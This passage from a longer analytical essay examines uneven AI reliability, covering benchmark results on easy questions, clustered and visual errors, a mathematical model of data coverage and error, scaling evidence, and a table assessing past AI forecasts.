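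| Model | SimpleBench | Humanity's First Exam, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.9% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 77.3% | 92.4% |

The two teams may have run the models with different settings, and with only 136 families, chance could move a score by several points. Neither is likely to explain the difference of almost 19 points between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on the exam. Most adults can answer the questions on both tests, yet a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. Performance is therefore jagged even among easy tasks, where one might have expected jaggedness to disappear first.

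### Mistakes in clumps

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if mistakes fell evenly on all the questions. If a model had the same chance p of answering every prompt correctly, and each answer were independent of the others, its every-time score would be p¹⁶. A single-try score of 96% would then give an every-time score of 52%, and 98% would give 72%. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of its answers right, which would give 70%, but its actual every-time score was 92.4%.

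The difference means that mistakes are concentrated in a few families. Astra gets 2.2% of answers wrong, which comes to an average of 0.35 mistakes in each set of 16. Only 7.6% of sets contain any mistake at all, so the sets that do must contain

0.35 / 0.076 ≈ 4.6

mistakes each. With evenly spread mistakes, a spoiled set would contain only about 1.2. So Astra is almost perfectly reliable on roughly 126 of the families, and on the other ten or so it gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

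These totals could mean that Astra fails one version of a question every time and passes the other three, or that it fails each of the four occasionally. The difference matters because a user who asks the same question three times and takes the most common answer will avoid most occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes every time.

Some mistakes are certainly persistent. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of visual understanding that the company built with Scale AI. In one example, models see a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and must say whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, so they are bearing it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered that the chains hung slack, on all three attempts. In another example, all three models said on every attempt that the crew preparing an aircraft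 for flight were visitors looking at it. Elorian picked these examples to make a point, so they don't show how common such errors are. But chance can't explain nine identical wrong answers from three companies' models, and asking again or asking a competitor's model would not have revealed the mistake.

One advantage of clumped mistakes is that a model that passes a task several times will probably keep passing it. A business can therefore learn something useful by testing a model on its own work, though it learns much less about similar-looking tasks it has not tried.

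### Trouble with pictures

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers on the exam. These included mistakes about an object's position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%).

Part of the explanation is that most of the exam is visual. It has 316 prompts with pictures and 228 with text alone, so pictures would account for 58% of the mistakes if both kinds were equally hard. The remaining 15 points reflect a real weakness, because even if all the other mistakes came from text prompts, a prompt with a picture produced on average about twice as many wrong answers as one without.

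Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual mistakes than with mistakes involving text and symbols. This is probably because a model can only reason about what it has taken in. When a question is in words, the model can copy out the relevant part and check it piece by piece, as DeepSeek's reasoning model did when it spelled out "DEEPSEEK" to count the Ds. A language model usually receives a picture as lists of numbers that describe small patches of it. If those numbers don't record which mug has steam above it, the model still lacks that information however long it reasons.

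*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes *ActiveVision*, a set of 85 problems that people solve by looking at a picture repeatedly. In one task, for example, they count tangled loops by following each one with their eyes. Three people averaged 96.1% on the test. The best of six models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved nine problems, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, weeks after Claude Fable had taken first place on SimpleBench. All three people got every tangled-loop problem right, and all six models got every one wrong. The gap between people and models was very large for a test that requires no knowledge, though companies have since replaced these models and the new ones may do better.

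Letting a model look at an image again doesn't always correct its mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on questions about scientific images and let them run code and inspect the images any number of times. They often answered incorrectly even after a long inspection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same, 60% against 59%. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show what would happen if one model looked more often, but it does make it less plausible that too few looks are the main problem.

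A right answer may also hide a weakness. In *Spatial-IQ*, Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) showed models computer-generated stacks of identical objects and asked for the total, including any hidden objects needed to hold up the rest. Separately, they asked nine simpler questions about the same stacks, such as how many columns there were and how many objects were visible. The best models often gave the right total but got the simpler questions wrong. People's answers were much more consistent with each other.

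Rim and colleagues do not claim that anyone must count a stack this way. But if a model gets the total right but miscounts the parts, it is hard to be confident that it will get the next stack right. They also trained models to work through the simpler questions in order and rewarded them for correct totals, which improved their counts of both the totals and the parts. Suitable training can therefore fix at least some failures of vision, once researchers know what to train for.

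### How the choice of questions affects the scores

The best models' 14% failure rate on the exam doesn't measure how often they fail ordinary requests. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required a question to be easy to explain, solvable by anyone, and shocking for an advanced model to get wrong. The exam excluded everyday questions that all five models answered correctly every time, which must be the great majority.

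This selection can distort the scores in either direction. It makes the exam much harder than normal use. But the questions reflect the weak points of five older models. A newer model may have different ones that nobody was looking for in May and June, and the exam would miss them. Some questions may also have been included because of a single unlucky slip and will look easier next time, as in Alexander's retest of Marcus's prompts.

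Only 16 of the 544 prompts are about common sense and everyday physics, the subject that occupied Cyc's staff for decades. Another 52 are about following strict instructions on format or wording, which no one in the 1980s listed among the great obstacles. Kelly and colleagues may have had other reasons for including so few common-sense prompts, but the simplest explanation is that the five models hardly ever failed such questions.

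People are not perfect on the exam either. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the five best models made fewer mistakes than they did. If the raters' mistakes had been spread evenly across the questions, they would have answered correctly 16 times in a row 21% of the time. Their mistakes were probably concentrated on certain questions too, which would make the real figure higher, but without an every-time score for people, it is impossible to say whether 85.8% is worse than human.

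The difference may lie more in the kind of mistake. A person who miscounts mugs has usually stopped paying attention, and will get the answer right when told to look again. The models that reported slack chains three times in a row could not correct themselves this way. Their wrong answers, like MYCIN's advice on cholera, gave the user no reason to check.

For scoring forecasts, the exam falls between a test of a named failure and a test of general robustness. Its questions are new, and DeepMind keeps 432 of them private, so companies can't easily train on them. But the 20 abilities it tests come from kinds of failure that users had already noticed. A high score therefore shows that a model has overcome those kinds of failure in general, rather than memorised the famous examples, but doesn't rule out other kinds.

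Rojas reports that DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December to find more everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes. If the organisers recorded how many questions entrants tried for each failure they found, they would have the number missing from Marcus's forecast for 2027.

### Does size make a model more reliable?

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained language models got more questions right overall, but still made mistakes on easy ones and gave wrong answers where older models would have avoided answering. The study covered models from 2023 and earlier. Since then, OpenAI has trained models to decline far more often when they don't know a fact, and the best models now answer about 97% of easy questions correctly, even when researchers choose questions that earlier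 models got wrong.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from size, because the leading companies don't publish the size of their models. Price and position in the product range are the best available guides. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of answers right on a single try. GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs a quarter as much per token, got 97.3%. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google sells as a mid-range model, came third with 96.8%, ahead of the company's flagship, Carbon. Among the best models, then, paying for the larger one improves reliability slightly or not at all.

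Across all 18 models the differences are much greater. The weakest had an every-time score of 18.6%, compared with Astra's 92.4%. Yet even the weaker models could solve nearly every family at least once. The lowest figure for this was 98.5% in Kelly and colleagues' chart of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost all the models can answer these questions, but the good ones do so more regularly.

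Artificial Analysis found the same thing with harder material. It ran each of its 161 image tasks three times and counted a task as solved only if all three answers were right. Many models answered a similar number of tasks correctly at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, did come first on this test, with 103 tasks to GPT-6 Astra's 101. This is another reason not to generalise from one ranking.

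Some older SimpleBench scores allow a cleaner comparison, because the companies did publish the sizes of those models. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 23.0%, and the slightly later Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 19.9%. The larger model had nearly six times the parameters and scored about three points higher, though the smaller one benefited from newer training methods. DeepSeek's V3 scored 18.9%. The company then trained the same network to reason step by step and released it as R1, which scored 30.9%. A version with further training reached 40.8%, more than double V3's score with the same number of parameters. Similarly, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scored 38.7%, while GPT-4.5, which the company called its largest model at release, scored 34.5%.

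This is fairly strong evidence that size alone did not lift SimpleBench scores from around 20% to above 90%. Size may still have contributed, because step-by-step training works much better on a network that is already large. The evidence also doesn't show whether reasoning will help as much with pictures, where it has helped least so far.

Reliability on easy steps matters most when an AI agent has to carry out many of them in a row. The every-time score is a poor guide here because it repeats versions of one question, whereas the steps of a real job are mostly different. Because mistakes cluster on certain questions, getting every version right is easier than it sounds. On a job of 16 unrelated steps, each as hard as an average question on the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 70% chance of finishing without a mistake, the same chance that evenly spread errors imply. After 31 such steps,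 its chance would be about even. Most steps in real work are easier than questions chosen because they fooled a model, and agents can check their work and undo mistakes. Checking catches slips, but it does little good when the model misreads a picture the same way each time.

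## Why can more data raise the average and leave surprising failures?

The best models answer nearly every easy question correctly but repeatedly fail a few. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, explains this by comparing an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system can do, and the planks between them are its guesses about everything else. Planks sag more on a longer span, just as the guesses are less reliable when the gap between those tasks is wider.

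Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Someone who trusts only spans under 6 metres should stay off this bridge, even though the engineer's average span looks safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

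If builders double the number of pylons, the spans become 1 and 4 metres. People still spend 80% of the way on the longer spans, and Gans partly uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as AI systems improve. But no span is now longer than 6 metres, so the person who stayed off the old bridge can cross safely.

### From the bridge to a formula

The full version places every task on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that drifts up and down at random along the line, and the difference between two tasks' answers has a variance equal to the distance between them. The system has the correct answers at randomly scattered points, averaging λ per unit of length. Between neighbouring points, it makes the best possible estimate by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next.

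For a task at distance d from the left end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

d(X − d)/X.

This is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap, where it equals X/4. Its average over the gap is X/6.

When points fall at random, the lengths of the gaps follow the density λe^(−λx), where x is a possible length, and the mean gap is 1/λ. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, in proportion to the gap's length. Multiplying the density by x, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives

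λ²xe^(−λx).

The mean of this second density is 2/λ, so the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the typical gap. Substituting 2/λ for X in X/6 gives a mean squared error of 1/(3λ).

The share of tasks in gaps longer than some length L is the area under the second density from L upwards, which works out to

(1 + λL)e^(−λL).

The expected squared error in a gap of length X never exceeds X/4, so for a person who can tolerate an expected squared error of 1, any gap of length up to L = 4 is acceptable.

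| Density of known points, λ | Mean squared error | Tasks in gaps longer than 4 | Tasks in gaps longer than four times the mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.008% | 9.2% |

Doubling the density from 1 to 2 halves the average error, but it cuts the share of tasks in dangerously long gaps to about a thirtieth of what it was. The last column doesn't change because every gap shrinks in the same proportion, so the standard deviation of the gaps stays equal to their mean.

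Gans writes that denser coverage "improves average quality without eliminating jaggedness", which is correct if jaggedness means relative unevenness. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* mentions the model in discussing whether scaling is near its limits. But the same formulas also support the optimists. If people keep doing the same tasks and tolerate the same size of error, unacceptable failures become very rare long before the average error reaches zero.

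How soon this happens depends on how much data it takes to raise λ, which measures coverage rather than the amount of training text. On a line, doubling the number of random points doubles their density and halves the average gap. But real tasks differ in many ways at once. If they varied along ten independent dimensions, halving the typical distance to a known point would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many points.

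### Data that falls where there is already plenty

In the basic model, new points are equally likely to fall anywhere. Gans notes that uneven density would leave some regions hard even for a system with very good coverage overall.

Suppose the density λ is 1 everywhere, and developers triple it on nine-tenths of the line, where new data is easy to find, but leave the last tenth alone. The mean squared error falls from 0.33 to 0.13, close to the 0.12 they would have reached by spreading the same number of new points evenly. But 0.92% of tasks now lie in gaps longer than 4, more than 50 times the 0.017% under the even spread. Almost all of these tasks are in the neglected tenth.

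Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, start from a more pessimistic picture of data. They treat a task such as language as a long list of separate patterns, ranked from the most common to the rarest. The pattern at rank k turns up with a probability proportional to k^(−α), where α is greater than 1. After D examples, the chance that a pattern of probability p has never appeared is (1 − p)^D. New examples mostly repeat common patterns, and the share of error that remains to be learned falls only as

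D^(−(α − 1)/α).

With α = 1.5, doubling the data removes about a fifth of the remaining error, and halving that error takes eight times as much data. An α of about 1.1 would give roughly the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models. Rare patterns therefore disappear far more slowly than long gaps do in the table. Zou and colleagues show that the exponent stays the same if each pattern must be seen several times instead of once. But they assume that learning one pattern doesn't help with the next, which is probably too pessimistic for language.

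Factual knowledge fits this pattern fairly well. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models improve mostly on frequent facts and need disproportionately more data to learn rare ones. Larger models do learn more of the rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, within one model family, accuracy on rare facts rose by about the same amount each time model size was multiplied by a fixed factor.

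Making a model larger helps much less in a language it has barely learned. *ADAGE* (2026) tests analogical reasoning in several languages. In Arabic, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models did no better than chance, while the largest, with 27 billion parameters, scored 70.1%. The largest scored 86.0% in Japanese but only 41.3% in Amharic. Every model, regardless of size, scored near chance in Amharic, between 24% and 41%. The researchers attribute these low scores to a weak grasp of Amharic rather than weak reasoning, which makes sense since the same models reason well in Japanese.

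Developers can do better than adding data at random. In the model, the mean squared error for any arrangement of points is

(1 + c²)/(6λ),

where c is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Random points have c = 1, and perfectly even spacing has c = 0. Even spacing therefore lowers the average error as much as doubling the density would, and at λ = 1 it leaves no gap longer than 1.

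The best place for a new point is the middle of the longest gap, because the benefit grows with the square of the gap's length. On the original bridge, a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span brings 16 times the benefit of one in the middle of a 2-metre span. But on a benchmark with one question per gap, both pylons would raise the score equally. Kochenderfer, Reuel and Koyejo (2026) similarly criticise real benchmarks, which usually average their questions as if all were equally valuable.

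Developers can add data to narrow the largest gap in coverage only if they know where it is. Failures nobody has noticed remain until general improvements happen to fix them.

### Bolder users

People also change what they ask for as a system improves. A lawyer who used a model to tidy emails may start asking it to draft contracts, where a smaller mistake does more harm.

Gans combines coverage and stakes in one number,

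R = 3λq,

where q is the largest squared error a user can accept. R is the acceptable error divided by the average error, and the share of tasks with unacceptable errors depends on nothing else. If the density doubles while the acceptable error halves, R stays the same. In the earlier example, λ would rise from 1 to 2 and the dangerous gap length would fall from 4 to 2, and the share of tasks in such gaps would still be 9.2%.

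Users who have come to trust the system may also start using it in areas that its data covers thinly. If λ is 2 for their usual work and they move a tenth of their tasks to an area where λ is only 0.5, the share of tasks in gaps longer than 4 rises from 0.3% to 4.3%, even though the system is no worse. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a later version of the paper, Gans (2026) states that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

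Experience has the opposite effect, because people learn which requests are safe and avoid the rest. They learn this quickly in a narrow routine and slowly in open-ended work. According to Gans, they can even be too cautious, because those who never retry a task that used to fail won't discover that a newer system can do it. When a system succeeds at a task they barely trusted it to do, they try a little more. The failure rate people see therefore depends on their habits as well as on the system, so steady complaints are weak evidence that systems have stopped improving.

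Users can safely apply what they learned about an old system to a new one only if the new one is no worse at any task. That always holds in the model, where an extra point can only shorten a gap, but real systems can get worse at some tasks while improving overall. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares 31 models on 1,485 problems. On 115 of them, or 7.7%, small models beat large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Selecting problems by their results exaggerates this difference, and better-suited prompts recovered some of the large models' ability. Still, a user who switched to a larger model without changing prompts would have met some new failures.

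### Learning a rule

The most pessimistic assumption in the bridge model may be that answers follow no pattern, so each known point helps only with questions close to it. If the correct answers lay on a straight line and the system knew this, two points would be enough to answer every question, however long the gaps. People can similarly learn addition without seeing every possible sum.

Many tasks have some structure like this, and a system that learns it can handle cases far from anything in its training data. Birthdays have none, and most of language and everyday life falls in between. A rule also has limits that examples may not reveal. The imaginary skin program that diagnosed measles in a car had correct rules but no information about where they stopped applying. Learning rules can therefore replace many small, scattered failures with a few large ones, each covering a class of cases.

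*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes a case in which relative unevenness was smaller in a larger model. Models usually divide a given text into tokens in one standard way, but the researchers divided it randomly. On questions in several languages, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters then lost 14.65% of its score, and one with 14 billion lost 10.84%. Both lost about seven points, because the larger model scored much higher to begin with. On mathematics problems, the two models started with nearly equal scores, and the smaller one lost 21.09% while the larger one lost 16.21%.

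The larger models may have learned more thoroughly that a word means the same thing however it is split. Whatever the explanation, the results are evidence against a general law that relative unevenness stays constant, though they cover only one kind of disturbance and a modest range of model sizes.

### Checking the answer

A system can also reduce its errors after training by reasoning for longer or looking something up. Gans treats this as obtaining one more piece of evidence about the answer. If the system's expected squared error was v and the new evidence has an error variance of s, combining them gives

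vs/(v + s).

With s = 1, an error of 9 falls to 0.9, while an error of 0.25 falls only to 0.2. The result cannot exceed s, however long the gap, so errors become "jagged but capped". This would remedy the failures that matter most, including ones nobody foresaw.

The formula depends on the new evidence having independent errors. Evidence from a search engine, a calculator or a proof checker comes close to meeting this condition. When a model processes the same picture again, its errors are often not independent, which is why the three models that reported slack chains in a photograph repeated the mistake on every attempt. Gans also considers the possibility that reasoning reduces every error by the same proportion, which would leave relative unevenness unchanged.

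A system that can't correct an unreliable answer can still decline to give it, if it can detect that the answer is unreliable. If the acceptable error is 1, a system that detected every answer exceeding it would refuse 3.8% of tasks at λ = 1 and 0.09% at λ = 2. Its gaps would remain but would no longer surprise anyone, which is nearly as good as removing them. MYCIN's advice on cholera, for example, would have been harmless if the program had detected that the case was beyond its competence.

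### Does uneven training make uneven ability inevitable?

Shu and Wei (2026) make another argument, about the training process instead of the data, in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Training consists of a limited number of small adjustments to a model's parameters. Each adjustment reduces the average prediction error, and it improves a particular ability only to the extent that both goals require similar changes to the parameters. They argue that abilities that barely affect prediction therefore receive little of the total training effort.

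They measure jaggedness as the variance of the gains. If G_i is how much ability i improves, m is the number of abilities and Ḡ is the average gain, then

J = (1/m) × Σ(G_i − Ḡ)².

Their main theorem gives a minimum for J. If W_i is the effort that went into ability i, then

J ≥ a² × (variance of the W_i) − K,

where a is the smallest gain that a unit of effort can bring and K is a correction for the size of the training steps. In other words, uneven effort must produce uneven gains.

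This doesn't follow from their assumptions, which allow the gain per unit of effort to vary between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a unit of effort adds two points in arithmetic but one in spelling. One unit on arithmetic and two on spelling would then add two points in each subject, so J would be zero despite the uneven effort. The theorem holds if every unit of effort brings the same gain, but its conclusion then adds little to that premise.

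Even with that repair, it would not show that weak abilities stay weak. If two abilities gain 10 and 20 points, J is 25. If a larger training run doubles both gains, J rises to 100, although the weaker ability now gains 20 points, as much as the stronger one did before. Shu and Wei also prove that when total effort is fixed, more effort for one ability leaves less for the others, but scaling raises the total. They acknowledge that abilities can help each other. Their only worked example is a simple case with two abilities, and they report no experiments.

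The underlying idea is still plausible, since common sense mistakes have very little effect on a language model's average loss. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of competition in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by training small networks of different widths on 32 tasks, some much more frequent than others. In their theory, a network with room for N features keeps the N that matter most, based on how often each feature comes up and how much it reduces error. As the theory predicts, the narrow networks used their capacity for common tasks and not for rare ones they could have learned.

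In another experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned a little each time the task returned, then forgot it as training on common tasks resumed. Larger networks kept what they had learned and built on it. Once a large network has mastered the common tasks, further training on them changes it too little to erase what it learned about the rare one. They then inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

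This is better evidence than the theorem, and it suggests that uneven training becomes less of a problem as models grow. But it applies only to tasks that appear in the training data, even if rarely, because training doesn't devote any of a network's capacity to features that never appear, however large the network is.

### Is relative unevenness falling?

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure unevenness separately from average ability. It expresses a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and uses the standard deviation of those numbers as a jaggedness index.

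Their example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and the index fell to 0.91. The newer model scored higher on both tasks and more evenly across them, but two tasks are too few to establish a trend. The older model already had 13.2 points out of 15 in mathematics, so most of the room for improvement was on the puzzles.

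But when Mathur and colleagues counted scientific ideas, the range across questions widened as the average rose. Their count has no upper limit, so a strong model can keep scoring higher on its best questions. Scores on an ordinary test bunch together as they approach 100%. So whether models look more or less jagged over time depends partly on whether the test has a maximum score.

### What each side has to assume

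In December 2025 Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", wrote in *The Shape of AI* on One Useful Thing that jaggedness "remains a key feature of AI". He contrasted models' skill at medical diagnosis with their trouble running a vending machine. His claim is about relative unevenness, so it could stay true even if failures of every kind became rarer. A sceptic who predicts that surprising failures will remain common must also assume either that new data will keep missing the areas where data is thin, or that people will attempt more ambitious tasks as fast as coverage grows.

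Optimists have to assume that tasks and tolerances stay fairly stable, and that extra data, general rules or independent checks also help with cases nobody has thought to test. A fixed set of questions, such as Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam or the older SimpleBench, meets the first condition, and the best scores on SimpleBench have risen quickly. Whether improvement extends to unforeseen cases is harder to establish. The most direct evidence would come from drawing a fresh random sample of real requests each year and marking the answers to the same standard. Researchers could then give each new model a sample of the first year's requests and mark its answers, to separate changes in the system from changes in what people ask of it.

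## Which errors recur, and do current forecasts repeat them?

The table splits the main forecasts from 1960 to 2026 into their parts, with a dash where the forecaster made no claim of that kind.

| Date | Forecaster | Input target | Named failure | General claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Bar-Hillel | – | No imaginable program could interpret "The box was in the pen" | Machines that can't learn will never consistently translate well | Failure: missed. General: not yet due |
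| 1987–89 | Lenat and colleagues | 50 million entries by the end of 1994 | – | Cyc would then learn mostly from text, and reach human-level knowledge about a decade later | All missed |
| 2009 | Halevy and colleagues | A billion or so examples | – | Enough for "many tasks" | Too vague to score |
| 2012 | Levesque and colleagues | – | A large collection of text would not help much with Winograd schemas | – | Missed |
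| 2015 | Hinton | – | – | Common sense within a decade | Too vague to score |
| 2016 | Musk | 6 billion miles | – | Worldwide approval at about that total | Input: met. General: missed |
| 2020 | Branwen | – | Errors like melting ice cream in a freezer would stop | Ever more human-like robustness | Failure: met. General: too vague to score |
| 2022 | LeCun | – | No text-trained model would learn that objects move with tables | – | Missed |
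| 2022 | Alexander | – | Image generators would stop mixing up objects in a few months | Few or no embarrassing errors before 2030 | Failure: met late. General: not yet due |
| 2022 | Marcus | – | – | Many reasoning failures in GPT-4 | Met |
| 2023 | Altman | – | – | No more talk of hallucinations by mid-2025 | Missed |
| 2023 | Suleyman | – | – | Hallucinations largely eliminated by 2025 | Too vague to score |
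| 2025 | Marcus | – | – | Clear failures still easy to find at the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2026 | Musk | 10 billion miles | – | Safe driving without supervision | Input: met. General: too vague to score |

So far, no optimist's forecast of general robustness in the table is rated "met". The only general claim with that rating is Marcus's about GPT-4, and Alexander expected the same thing. Optimists did better on named failures. Models overcame the ones optimists picked, sometimes late, and also the ones sceptics had called permanent. Fourteen well-known forecasts are too few to give a success rate, but they are enough to show whether the same mistakes recur.

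### Inputs and thresholds

Several forecasters assumed that a certain amount of knowledge or data would guarantee the result they predicted. Musk's 2016 plan is the clearest case, because Tesla's customers did drive the 6 billion miles and worldwide approval did not follow. Cyc never held 50 million entries, so its defenders can say that nobody tested Lenat's forecast.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish grind from insight. Grind is hard work and money applied to a known method, and managers can estimate it fairly well from past projects. Insight is a new, unexpected idea, and nobody can say when one will arrive. A forecast based on grind is only as good as the argument that grind alone will reach the goal. Musk left that argument out, which Armstrong and Sotala found was common among people who predicted human-level AI from the growth of computing power.

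Forecasting from the amount of input is sometimes reasonable. By 2005 Och had measured how much each doubling of translated text raised his system's score, and his forecast was about that same score. More text was still improving such systems twelve years later. Musk offered no measurements connecting miles of supervised driving to the safety of unsupervised driving.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's crossover had a different weakness, because they proposed a threshold without measuring how fast Cyc, at several different sizes, learned by reading. Such thresholds can exist. Koehn and Knowles found that neural translation overtook the older method at around 15 million words of training data, and they could see this because they had trained both systems on a wide range of amounts. Anyone who proposes a threshold should be able to state the performance at half and a quarter of that amount.

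### Tests and moving targets

Some of the earliest AI researchers treated chess skill as a measure of intelligence as a whole. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a 1983 history saying that young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s expected great chess playing to reveal the core of human thought. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late, and it could play only chess. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Winograd schemas, which models solved without acquiring reliable common sense.

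Methods that succeed on a narrow test do sometimes work on other tasks. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, in a discussion with his colleague Max Farrens, that researchers invented the transformer to beat existing translation systems, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and making images too. Models that reason step by step began with high-school mathematics and simple programming and are now useful in many fields. The transformer's design contains nothing specific to translation, whereas Deep Blue's builders had put a great deal of chess knowledge into their machine. That difference would have been a reasonable ground for optimism in 2017, but people still had to try the transformer on other tasks to find out whether it worked.

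A forecaster can also move the target. Musk's figure rose from 6 billion miles to 10 billion about three months after Tesla's supervised total passed 6 billion, although the two figures measured slightly different things. Others have postponed a predicted date before it arrived. Muehlhauser records that the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Sceptics also move the target when they answer each success with a slightly harder puzzle and call the new one the real test.

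Replacing a test can still be right. Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag because models had learned to recognise the machine-written answers in SWAG, so the old test would have overstated their ability. Replacing a test does harm when readers can no longer see the old forecast. The SimpleBench team handled this well by crossing out its claim that people outperformed every model while leaving the words legible.

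### Credit for scale, and the word "never"

People can easily credit scale for gains that had other causes, because developers usually change several other things when they make a model larger. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 provide the clearest evidence, because extra training in step-by-step reasoning more than doubled the SimpleBench score without adding any parameters. Someone who saw only the release dates and scores might well have assumed that the company had built a larger network.

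"More data" can be misleading in the same way. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that changes in the text explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than changes in design did. But the main improvements were better methods for filtering text and producing synthetic text, so a model trained in 2026 would have learned from better material than one trained on the same number of words in 2019. They compared data with design, so their result doesn't show how much size contributed.

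In some experiments, size does explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues found rare tasks that only their larger language models learned, and they could attribute this to size because they had changed the size and kept the tasks the same.

The sceptics' characteristic mistake is to call a particular failure permanent. LeCun's claim about the table is the clearest example, and Bar-Hillel's about the pen is the most instructive, because it held for more than half a century before it proved wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes from such cases that researchers should repeat a failed test on each new model. It argues that most published failures belong to models that companies have since replaced, so they are no evidence of what the next model can't do. That is a little too strict, because a weakness that survives several generations, as trouble with pictures has, is some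 evidence that the next model will share it, though not evidence about every future model. Sceptics have a stronger case when they can explain why more scale won't fix a failure, as Kalai and colleagues did for guesses at birthdays missing from the training text.

### Are AI forecasters usually too optimistic?

People often respond to optimistic forecasts by saying that AI researchers always promise too much. Armstrong and Sotala appeared to confirm this in 2012. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that people most often put it 15 to 25 years away, too far off for anyone to prove them wrong soon. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that both looked like earlier failed predictions.

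The comparison with non-experts was mistaken. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala thought a column in their spreadsheet recorded whether an expert had made each prediction, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. People such as Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Both men accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 27% of those by AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for people working specifically on human-level AI and 47% for futurists. The samples are small, but they suggest that the habit was strongest among those most invested in the idea.

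Most forecasts about brittleness that gave a date had a shorter horizon than the usual 15 to 25 years. In 1989 Lenat put Cyc's crossover about five years away, Hinton allowed ten years for common sense, and Altman and Suleyman allowed about two for hallucinations. The main exception is the 1987 forecast that Cyc would reach human-level knowledge in 17 to 20 years. The others cover the length of a project or a product plan, which makes them easier to check and bolder than most forecasts.

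Muehlhauser's review is also evidence against constant hype about AI. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that most experts afterwards stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the early failures. Many experts were cautious even near the peak. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

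Recent forecasts have more often been too low, at least for benchmark scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about the future of AI and other risks, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and subject experts 8.6%.

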